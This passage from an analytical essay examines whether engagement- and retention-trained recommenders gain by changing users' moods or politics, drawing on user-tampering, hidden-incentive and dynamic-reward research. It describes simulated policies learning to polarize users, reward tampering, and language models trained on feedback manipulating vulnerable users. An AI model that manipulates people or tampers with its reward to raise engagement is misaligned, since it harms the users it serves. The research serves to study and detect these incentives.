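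Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues present this as support for emotional de-escalation, but they raised the vulnerability score by hand, and nothing in the feed could change it, so *b* is zero in the notation used for Dana. The test shows that the formula reorders films as intended, but not whether anyone would feel better.

### Misreading engagement

According to Rand and Hendrix, Firullo calls the escalation between obsessive users and their feeds a "cursed equilibrium". The idea concerns the recommender's failure to tell obsession from enjoyment, not the user's mood. Stanford University's *Trust & Safety Research Conference 2024 Draft Agenda* (2024) lists it as a five-minute talk, and the interview with Rand contains no equations. In game theory, the term usually has a narrower meaning, describing players who underestimate how much other players' actions depend on what those players privately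 know. This narrower meaning fits a recommender that ignores how much Dana's dwelling depends on her mood.

In one of Firullo's examples, someone with cancer opens Instagram for a distraction but gets ads about cancer treatments because of their earlier searches. The example involves no obsession and needs only a profile that reflects an outside stress. It is a separate question whether the ads also lower the person's mood, and another whether a lower mood leads to more engagement with such ads.

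*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) develops a formal model of a similar mistake. Platforms infer preferences from behavior, which works only if people consistently choose what they want. In the model, users can have inconsistent preferences, so more engagement may not mean they are better off. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that algorithms should infer people's mental states as well as predict their behavior. Their example is a smart pantry that learns what to stock from what its owner eats. If Dana ate ice cream every night of her bad week, the pantry would order more. These arguments explain why a recommender could misread a low mood as a taste, but they don't cover how the feed then affects her mood.

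A platform could also show harmful content without misreading its users. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Jiménez-Durán, shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from harmful content if the content goes together with more time on the platform.

### Mood and reward learning

Neuroscientists including Eran Eldar, Yael Niv and Robb Rutledge have built models that treat mood as a state that changes over time. In these models, mood depends less on how good events are than on whether they are better or worse than expected. In some versions, mood also affects how rewarding the next event feels, which creates a feedback loop inside the person. The researchers tested the models mainly with games and gambling tasks in which people won or lost money and rated how they felt. The tasks did not include a recommender that adapted to the player's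 mood.

The two equations would change if Dana's mood depended on surprise. The first funeral video in a feed of cooking clips may lower her mood more than the fortieth in a feed she already expects to be sad. In that case *b* would shrink as she got used to the feed, and a gain that began above 1 could fall below 1 without any change in the recommender. An experiment could test this by comparing how the same videos affect mood in the first and fourth weeks of a sad feed.

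## User tampering: policies that gain by changing the user

User tampering is the claim that training can favor a policy because of how the policy changes the user. In the two equations for Dana, by contrast, the recommender only reacts to what she watches, and any effect on her mood is a by-product.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). An algorithm rewarded for clicks can look for items a person already likes to click on, but Russell argues that it can do better by changing the person's preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm would push users toward extremes. Russell wrote as though this were already happening, but Kasirzadeh and Evans found no earlier work that had formalized or demonstrated the idea.

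A simpler explanation for a feed full of extreme posts is that they get more clicks right away. A myopic policy would then show them too, and any change in the user would be accidental. Evidence for Russell's claim has to show that the policy would have chosen differently if its recommendations had no effect on the user.

### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans make the claim precise with a *causal influence diagram*, which shows what a decision can affect and how those effects reach the reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one variable can affect another, and a dashed arrow into a square marks information available when the decision is made. The arrows can't form a cycle, so the diagram has to spread a feedback loop over time, with one set of shapes for Friday and another for Saturday.

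The first diagram shows only what the recommender records. At each step *t*, the recommender can use the recorded state Sₜ to choose the recommendation Aₜ. Both affect the next recorded state, Sₜ₊₁. Comparing Sₜ with Sₜ₊₁ gives the reward Rₜ, such as a point for a click.

This diagram can't explain why Alice and Bob, the two students with identical records, react differently to the next article. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the hidden user state to the diagram as θ. One new arrow runs from the user state to the next recorded state, because what people are like affects what they click on. Another runs from the recommendation to the next user state, because what people see can change them. Together, the two arrows open a new path:

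Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

In Dana's case, Friday's recommendation changes her mood, her mood affects what she watches on Saturday, and her watching determines Saturday's reward.

Designers can't remove this path by recording less, because a user's state affects the record of her recent reactions, and a recommender needs that record to plan for later rewards. Rewarding watch time instead of clicks doesn't remove it either. Kasirzadeh and Evans model that case with a second hidden variable for how the user responds to an item, and recommendations can change that variable too.

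### Incentives to control a variable

The diagrams come from work on the incentives of AI systems. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable as the ability of a decision to change the expected reward by way of that variable. To test for one, imagine that Dana gets the usual recommendations but is in the mood that some other video would have left her in. If this changes the expected reward, there is a control incentive on her mood. In symbols, the condition is

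E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy. Here U is the total reward, and U(X_d) is the total reward if the variable X alone took the value it would have had after decision *d*. Both averages depend on the information available when the decision is made.

A control incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the reward. Losing her job affects how Dana watches, but no recommendation caused the job loss, so there is no incentive to control it. If the feed also makes her sleep badly, but her sleep never affects her viewing, there is still no control incentive, although the harm to Dana is real. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects like this one.

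A path in the diagram shows that an incentive could exist, but not how strong it is. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system with little influence over people will probably have no incentive to change them. In the experiments on feeds, average effects on mood over several weeks were mostly too small to detect, so for most users a policy may have little to gain from changing their mood. Everitt and colleagues do suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and that posts which stir strong emotions could therefore raise the click rate, but they offer this as an illustration and don't test it.

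An incentive in this sense doesn't require an intention. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) explains control incentives as the variables an agent "wants" to influence, with the quotation marks in the original. The definition only compares expected rewards, so it applies equally to a policy that is a table of numbers.

### When tampering is learnable, and when a policy exploits it

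Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if, at some step, the system can change the user's state in a way that would increase the system's expected reward. They say a policy *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one recorded state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations could not change the user.

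The second definition is more useful for Dana. Suppose the policy shows her a funeral video. We then ask what its twin, trained in a world where videos don't affect people, would have shown someone with the same record. If the twin would also have shown the funeral video, that recommendation isn't evidence of exploitation, however bad it makes her feel.

Neither definition mentions harm. A recommender might introduce Dana to a series on Italian cooking that she then follows happily for months. Its twin might have stuck with her old favorites, because in its world nobody develops new interests. The first recommender would count as exploiting user tampering. The definitions identify policies that gain by influencing the user, but someone still has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as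 four separate questions, and these definitions address only the first.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a paper on chatbots, uses "tampering" more narrowly, to mean deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to people's values. By that standard, lowering Dana's mood for an evening might not qualify.

### Changing the user or changing the reward

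User tampering resembles *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that computes its reward, in the simplest case by rewriting its own scoring code. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyze several fixes in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In one, the system judges all future outcomes by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Another uses the reward function that would have resulted if the system had followed a fixed, safe policy.

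Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that these fixes don't carry over, because the two kinds of tampering have different causal structures. Their recommender's reward stays at one point per click, but the transition function changes because the user becomes more likely to click. Holding the reward function fixed therefore doesn't help, since the policy never altered it.

An engineer can't make the fixes apply by treating Dana's preferences as the reward function. The fixes require a reward function that is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the state of the world, but Dana's preferences directly affect what she clicks on.

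Everitt and colleagues classify Russell's example differently. If social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, as Russell hypothesizes, and if the system's task is to serve useful content, they count this as reward tampering. In that case, a like measures usefulness, and changing Dana's mood makes that measurement unreliable.

The disagreement is mostly about what the reward is for. If the platform only wants clicks, its measurements are accurate and the policy has found a way to get more clicks. If clicks are supposed to show that Dana finds the videos useful, the platform also has a measurement problem. Everitt and colleagues have fixes for corrupted measurements, but these need a reward function that can determine from past observations whether the task was done, and engagement records alone don't show whether a video was useful to Dana.

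### A simulation with thirty recommendations

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm would learn to tamper by simulating a recommender that chooses among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. The "strong left" user clicks on these with probabilities of 40%, 10% and 10%, respectively, and the "moderate left" user with probabilities of 30%, 25% and 10%. Two right-wing users have the same probabilities in reverse order, and a centrist has probabilities of 20%, 40% and 20%.

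Each episode has 30 recommendations. The recommender receives one point per click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as earlier ones. Whenever a left-wing user gets a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by between 1% and 10% of its current value, up to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing posts likewise make right-wing users more likely to click on right-wing posts. Recommendations don't change the click probabilities of centrist users.

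The policy never observes these probabilities, only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user has clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with tabular *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every recommendation in every state and updates it by trial and error. Large platforms would need a version with neural networks. They chose the tabular version because it provably converges toward the best policy, whereas a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward.

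They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click on. For right-wing users, the pattern was the same with left and right swapped. The centrist user saw a mix that matched their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four new users who were not part of the training.

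A rough calculation shows why the second phase yields a net gain in clicks. Giving the strong left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, but it raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post by about 2 percentage points. About 14 of those later posts make up the loss. The table rests on three assumptions: 22 recommendations remain after the first phase, the right-wing posts come first, and each has the average effect of 5.5%.

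| Right-wing posts | Chance of a click on left-wing posts afterwards | Expected clicks in 22 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 47% | 9.2 |
| 7 | 58% | 9.4 |
| 11 | 72% | 9.0 |

The best number of right-wing posts is about seven, which matches the length of the second phase, but showing that many gains only about 0.6 clicks, or 7%. With 100 recommendations left, twelve right-wing posts would raise the expected total from 40 clicks to 67, because the simulated polarization never wears off.

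### What the simulation supports

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulation. They based it on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing a lot of content from the opposing side can increase polarization. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't claim to have modeled this effect accurately. Their simulated users become polarized even by posts they don't click on, and they never close the app. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) instead models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. In that model, under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these people's opinions.

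The simulation therefore can't show that real feeds polarize people, or that doing so would increase the algorithm's reward. But it does show that if both are true, an ordinary learning algorithm can find the strategy from clicks alone, without being given the user's opinions or a description of the strategy. This is an advance on Russell's argument, which left open whether an algorithm would find such a strategy.

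The centrist is a partial control. If the policy had shown opposing posts only to learn about its users, or because of some quirk of training, we would expect a similar phase for the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans don't report training the twin policy that their definition calls for, but its behavior is easy to predict here, because without the polarizing effect there would be no reason to spend a quarter of the episode on posts that a strong left user clicks on 10% of the time.

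Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared tampering with a simple policy that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has the highest click rate so far. This safer policy earned a similar total reward, yet repeated training runs kept converging on tampering, which they find worrying. They are right that a small advantage was enough. But the small advantage also means that the incentive to tamper was weak, and it might have disappeared if even a few users had left during the second phase.

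The simple policy also polarizes the user somewhat. Its ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, enough to raise the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to about 48%. This accidental polarization produces some of the policy's reward, so the comparison probably understates how much reward polarization adds.

In the 2021 version of the paper, Kasirzadeh and Evans concluded that a media recommender built only with reinforcement learning must be either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. In the 2023 version, they instead urged significant caution until developers have workable protections. The later position fits the evidence better, since a small simulation with an assumed effect can't establish what is commercially viable.

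### What a policy would have to give up to make Dana sad

Kasirzadeh and Evans didn't simulate mood, so their results don't show whether their argument applies to sadness. To gain by making Dana sad, a policy would have to show her a sad video when something else would have held her attention longer. Her lower mood would then have to make her watch enough extra to make up for that lost time before the mood wore off or she closed the app.

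Suppose that on an ordinary day Dana would watch a cooking clip for 30 seconds but swipe past a sad video after five. Showing her the sad video instead reduces her watch time by 25 seconds. If it also makes her watch the next video for a little longer, and this effect shrinks by 5% with each further video, the total gain is 20 times the first one. The first gain would then have to be more than 1.25 seconds to make up for the loss. If the effect shrinks by 20% each time, it would have to be more than five seconds.

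Five seconds is very little time for a video to make anyone sad. The political simulation avoids this difficulty by letting posts polarize people who ignore them. Sad videos that Dana skips probably have little effect on her mood, and the policy loses little or no watch time on the ones she watches to the end. The best opportunity for the policy would be a video that lowers her mood a lot and that she watches for almost as long as she would watch the alternative.

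After Dana loses her job, she watches sad videos to the end, so even a myopic policy would show her more of them. The policy doesn't have to give up any immediate reward to do this, and a mood loop could form without user tampering. Most reports of feeds that grew sadder along with their users describe this pattern, in which people lingered on sad videos and then got more of them.

Once Dana recovers and starts swiping past sad videos again, a policy that follows her watch time will gradually drop them, but a policy that gains from her low mood might bring them back even though she no longer watches them for long.

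Tampering also requires training that rewards later engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for long-term engagement in several parts of its service. This meets one condition for tampering, but it isn't evidence that Pinterest's recommender changes anyone's mood.

### What the logs would show

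To detect this kind of policy, investigators would need records of the videos Dana saw, the videos the system could have shown her at each moment, and how long it predicted she would watch each one. They could then look for sad videos that the policy chose over others with longer predicted watch times. They would also have to rule out exploration as the reason for those choices.

| In the logs | Following watch time | Exploring | Lowering mood for later gain |
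|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted watch time of the sad videos | As high as the alternatives | Often lower, and uncertain | Lower, even when the prediction is reliable |
| When they appear | After she lingers on similar videos | When the system has little data on her reaction | Before periods of longer watching |
| If she keeps swiping past them | They become rarer | They become rarer | They continue as long as they increase later watching |
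| Users whose mood doesn't affect their watching | Same treatment | Same treatment | Few such videos |

Exploration can look like tampering, because it also gives up watch time now for more later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes what can happen when a platform temporarily shows people content that its ranking would rarely have chosen. Their reactions give the system new information about their preferences, which can change their feeds afterwards. An unexpected sad video followed by a lasting change in Dana's feed could therefore mean only that the system has learned something about her. If so, she should see fewer of these tests as the system collects more data on her reactions.

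Content that upsets people can also get immediate engagement. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest and fills users' feeds accordingly. If infuriating posts get strong engagement right away, a policy that shows them sacrifices no immediate engagement, and a myopic ranking would produce the same feed. From the outside, that feed could still look like the second phase of the political simulation.

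Even a clear sacrifice in the logs wouldn't show that mood was the reason. A platform may limit how many similar videos appear in a row, or its predictions may be wrong. The Italian cooking series could also produce low watch time followed by a long period of high watch time. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know how Dana felt, for example from short daily surveys, and whether her later watching rose only when her mood had fallen.

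Automated accounts could help outside researchers with part of this. In the political simulation, the policy responds only to counts of posts and clicks, so a program that clicked like a left-wing user would get the same run of right-wing posts as that user, even though a program can't be polarized. Researchers could have accounts copy the early viewing of people whose mood strongly affects what they watch, then swipe quickly past every sad video. If sad videos kept appearing more often than equally unpopular videos on other subjects, the accounts' watch time would not explain it.

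## Which training methods act on the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender to count later clicks almost as much as immediate ones. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 removes the weight on later clicks, but it may not make the policy myopic. Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that other parts of the training process can still favor policies with better results later on.

### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

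Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for some behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would pick up the behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose that making Dana sad would raise her watch time over the following week. Any ranker trained to increase watch time then has an incentive to make her sad. But the incentive is hidden from a ranker that learns only from how long she watches the current video, because its training doesn't connect Friday's video with Sunday's watching. Training on the whole week's watch time could reveal the incentive. The ranker still might not act on it, perhaps because the effect is too hard to learn or because better cooking clips raise watch time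 more.

A recommender that doesn't tamper with its users today may therefore start to do so after a change in training, even if its performance measure stays the same. A hidden incentive is also hard to distinguish from one that a weak learner has failed to exploit. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple problems, which they call unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner passes if it does not act on the incentive to change its own future data.

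### Two unit tests

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, and its penalty is the squared error. The best prediction for each number is 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly 0 on the next step, and so perfectly predictable.

Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average error of 2 per step. One that always predicts just over 0.5 for the first number adds 0.25 to its error there but removes the error on the second, which lowers the total to 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't produce this strategy because it adjusts each prediction to reduce the present error, which pulls the first prediction back toward 0.

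The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the present step but lowers the reward on the next step by a full point. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With the discount factor γ at 0, the learner should defect, so cooperation counts as failure in this test. Cooperating has the same structure as a recommender giving up some of Dana's watch time now to change how she responds to the next video.

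Learners with ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an *outer loop*, a second process that compares learners and adjusts them based on their results. They mainly used *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but those in large populations often failed both tests.

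One reason is that the outer loop compares learners after their earlier moves have had time to affect their rewards. A learner that happens to cooperate a lot does well, so the outer loop copies it. Large populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because learners sometimes failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

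Krueger and colleagues found some support for both explanations. When the outer loop used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, learners failed only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning with γ at 0 and no outer loop failed in 10 of 30 runs, so the correlation alone can be enough. But it failed only when they gave the learner an artificial first memory and a fixed starting state. Without these, it always learned to defect.

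The same kind of correlation could mislead a ranker about Dana. Suppose that in her usual mood she watches cooking clips for 20 seconds and sad videos for 10, and in a low mood she watches cooking clips for 35 seconds and sad videos for 25. She prefers cooking clips in either mood. But if sad videos come in long runs that lower her mood, her recorded average will be about 25 seconds for sad videos and 20 for cooking clips. A myopic ranker that compares these averages will choose the sad videos.

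### Ten types of user and ten types of article

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, which learned to predict what ten types of user would click on. Showing users of one type an article in the top position always made them more interested in similar articles. They also visited more often if they liked the article and less often if they disliked it. Because these effects were built in, the simulation can show whether an outer loop makes the changes larger, but not whether real recommenders change people.

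Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience.

The accuracy gain might explain the result, because more accurate recommenders also change users faster in the runaway model by Jiang and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those with population-based training had changed their users more than the ordinary ones had, but below that level they had changed them less. This pattern appeared only when the starting mix of users was fairly even and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests.

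The recommenders without an outer loop also changed their users, even though their training hid the incentive to do so. They were trained to predict clicks, and the articles they showed changed what users wanted to click on.

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* to hide the incentive from the outer loop. It runs several copies of the environment and keeps moving each learner to a different copy, so a learner that gives up reward to improve its situation leaves the benefit to the next learner in that copy. In the unit tests, this reduced failures to near the usual level, although learners in the smallest populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

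In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on how much users changed under population-based training. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. All the copies started with the same users, but each copy's users then changed in different ways, so the best recommendations for one copy's users could be wrong for another's. A platform that rotated its rankers among groups of real users might have the same problem, since each ranker would keep receiving users whose habits another ranker had shaped.

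### Whether A/B tests can act as an outer loop

Platforms already have a process that resembles an outer loop. In an *A/B test*, they give two versions of a ranker to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. If engineers repeatedly keep whichever version brings more people back, they select for long-run effects even if both versions rank videos only by the immediate response. Suppose one version happens to show more sad videos, and the resulting low mood brings people back more often. The engineers would see more return visits and might launch that version without knowing what caused the rise.

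This is an argument by analogy, because Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with automated outer loops in toy problems, not with A/B tests on a platform. The analogy is strongest where tests are frequent and measure outcomes that users' later behavior can affect.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. They care most about long-run outcomes, but typical tests last from three days to three months, which is too short to measure those outcomes directly, so platforms usually estimate them from short-run results.

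How much this matters depends on how quickly the effects appear. The participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users takes around a month to reach half its long-run size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a two-week test would capture only about 30% of the long-run effect. Moods last for hours to weeks, so the test could capture much of any gain from changing them, but it would be less likely to capture gains from slow changes in people's beliefs.

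In most cases a longer test would not change the decision. At Netflix, launch decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The exceptions include changes to content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from its ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

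In both cases, a platform selecting for long-run engagement would have kept the ranking with less trashy content. An outer loop can therefore favor changes that help users as well as changes that harm them. If low mood eventually makes people leave, a ranker that lowers mood should do worse in long tests.

A/B tests may also be a weaker outer loop than population-based training. They usually compare changes that engineers propose, whereas population-based training copies whole sets of learned parameters many times in a single run. According to Sigerson and colleagues, launch decisions also depend on costs and benefits that the metrics don't include. If each new test randomly reassigns users, both versions receive a similar share of people whom earlier rankers have changed. As with context swapping, a version then gains only from changes in users that improve its results during its own test.

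Short tests can also favor the wrong version. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a model in which better recommendations and a larger audience go together in the long run. In that model, a one-period A/B test can still give conflicting signals about recommendation quality and the share of users who leave.

### Retraining on long-run metrics

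*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise argument that ordinary retraining can give a seemingly myopic ranker a long horizon. It considers a system that predicts a long-run metric for each item and always recommends the item with the highest prediction. YouTube used watch time over a whole session as such a metric in 2016.

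In the earlier example of videos A and B, a ranker that predicts only how long Dana will watch the current video picks A. A ranker that predicts her total watch time for that video and the next picks B, because the total is 65 seconds with B and 60 with A. It picks B even though it makes only one choice at a time and does no planning.

After deployment, the system retrains on what people did under the new policy. Its predictions then reflect the recommendations this policy makes later in the session, and choosing the recommendation with the highest prediction improves the policy again. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with sufficiently accurate predictions, this process converges on the same policy reinforcement learning would find. They acknowledge that such predictions are hard to obtain, that real users and content keep changing, and that platforms also filter and rearrange recommendations.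 They don't test the argument on a real platform.

A large gain in a long-run metric doesn't show that a system changed its users. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that a recommender using early signs of long-term engagement raised the 60-day minutes per recommendation of recently released shows by over 50%. According to the paper, this was probably because the recommender identified sooner which shows people would stick with.

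### Bob and the length of the horizon

To study when influencing a person pays, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the person's own judgments can change. In their *Dynamic Reward MDP*, the person has a *cognitive state* θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model consists of

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

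where S is the set of external states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. The transition function T now covers changes in both kinds of state. R_θ is a separate reward function for each cognitive state, so the same recommendation can be worth different amounts depending on which version of the person judges it.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates this influence −100 and being left alone 10. In his influenced state, he rates the influence 100 and being left alone −100. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

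Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's judgments, each made in his state at that moment. If it influences him at each of *H* steps, the total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), because only the first judgment comes from his natural state. If it never influences him, the total is 10*H*.

| Horizon (H) | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
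| 10 | 800 | 100 |

For any horizon above 2, the best policy always influences Bob. In his natural state, Bob would have valued ten steps of influence at −1,000, but this objective uses the influenced Bob's judgment for nine of the ten steps. It is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. They argue that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning implicitly use it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

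A myopic policy would leave Bob alone if he started in his natural state, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories because that earns 100 rather than −100. A myopic ranker would likewise keep showing Dana sad videos once she lingers on them.

Related strategies have appeared in larger trained systems, at least with simulated users. In 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reported that language models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate the vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

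Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states who can't return from the second to the first. Suppose some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it. Then, with a long enough horizon, the best policy always causes the change, because the reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the gain continues. If the change loses 30 minutes of watch time and then adds a minute a day, the gain makes up for the loss after 30 days.

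This theorem doesn't cover Dana's mood, or even Bob, because both can return to their earlier state. Once her mood recovers, the gain from a sad video stops growing, however long the horizon. To keep gaining, a policy would have to keep lowering her mood, and the extra watching would have to outweigh the repeated loss.

### Why a short horizon is not a complete solution

Shortening the training horizon removes some incentives. A policy trained with a five-step horizon can't learn a form of influence that takes ten steps, and it has less time to recover any reward it gives up. But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes people trust the recommendations less, so it can be the best choice for a myopic policy despite being a bad one over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

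Carroll and colleagues call this an incentive for influence, because every policy that is optimal over the short horizon changes the user compared with having no system. Their definition includes changes that are only side effects. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the myopic policy has an incentive to show clickbait but none to make people distrustful, because distrust doesn't increase its reward.

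A longer horizon might remove clickbait but reward encouraging addictive use, although Carroll and colleagues raise this only as a hypothetical. Influence also doesn't always become more rewarding as the horizon grows. In one of their constructed examples, influencing a person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the rewards eventually turning negative. Leaving the person alone gains 1 point per step, so influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

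Suppose a low mood made Dana watch more for a week and then drove her off the app. Training a policy on her viewing over the next week would reward it for lowering her mood, while training it on only the next video or on the whole next year might not.

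## Recommenders trained for retention, and whether low mood pays

*Retention* means that users come back to a platform. Engineers track it with figures such as the share of users who return the next day or the number of daily active users. Several platforms now train or tune their recommenders for retention, and their engineers have published their methods. Such a system could benefit from Dana's low mood if she watched more and still came back as often, but it would do worse if the low mood drove her away.

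### YouTube and Kuaishou

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early reinforcement learning system at YouTube. It was one of several programs that proposed videos for a separate model to rank. The system chose among millions of videos based on a summary of the user's past videos, clicks and watch time. A video that the user didn't click on earned no immediate reward. Each recommendation also got credit for the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a video recommended on Friday evening could get credit for the rest of that evening but not for the user's return on Sunday.

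The largest gain in viewing time, 0.85%, came from adapting the training to pages that show several videos at once. Both versions in that test had the same reward, so the figure doesn't measure what a longer horizon adds. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on the same method.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, rewards its recommender directly for users' return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy, which the company has fully launched. Its state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behavior, and the videos and reactions from the last three requests, each of which returns six videos. Its action is a set of eight weights that determine how much each prediction, such as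 watch time, likes or comments, counts in the ranking.

This policy can't select sad videos directly, but it can give watch time more weight relative to likes. On Dana's bad weekend, that would probably show her more of the grief videos she watches to the end without pressing "like".

The policy is rewarded mainly for short gaps between sessions, and also for watch time and interactions. The discount factor of 0.95 applies per session, so a gap 14 sessions ahead still counts about half as much as the next one. For someone who opens the app twice a day, 14 sessions take a week, which is long enough for a low mood to affect many of the visits that count toward the policy's total reward.

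In a live test against a standard method for tuning the weights, the policy's advantage settled after about 100 days at 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily active users and 0.053% higher next-day retention. This test didn't isolate the effect of the horizon either. In a simulator built from Kuaishou's data, raising the discount factor of a simplified version of the policy from 0 to 0.9 shortened users' average time to return from 2.00 days to 1.96.

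To reduce noise, Cai and colleagues divide each return time by a second model's prediction of it. This may weaken the policy's incentive to change users. If the second model already predicts a quick return from Dana's record after a sad weekend, the policy gets little reward when she returns quickly. But they cap the ratio at 3, so the policy is penalized no more when she stays away for a month than when she takes three times as long as predicted.

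### Pinterest's substitutes for retention

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Pinterest engineers looked for behavior that correlates with returning later, and trained ordinary prediction models on it instead of using reinforcement learning. Among people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days a week for the next two. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth predicted this increase. After the engineers adjusted for how much each person saw, people who skimmed many subjects were less likely to become more active.

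The ranking models use a person's history to score each candidate image. They predict immediate reactions as well as saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. The system lowers the score of images that people tend to open and leave within about a second, and raises the score of images outside the person's established interests. The training labels come from what the person does during the rest of the same day, so even this "long-term" objective has a fairly short horizon.

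On the home feed, rewarding later downloads and screenshots led to 0.36% more "successful sessions", which are sessions with at least one action such as a save or a search. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%.

### Other recent deployments

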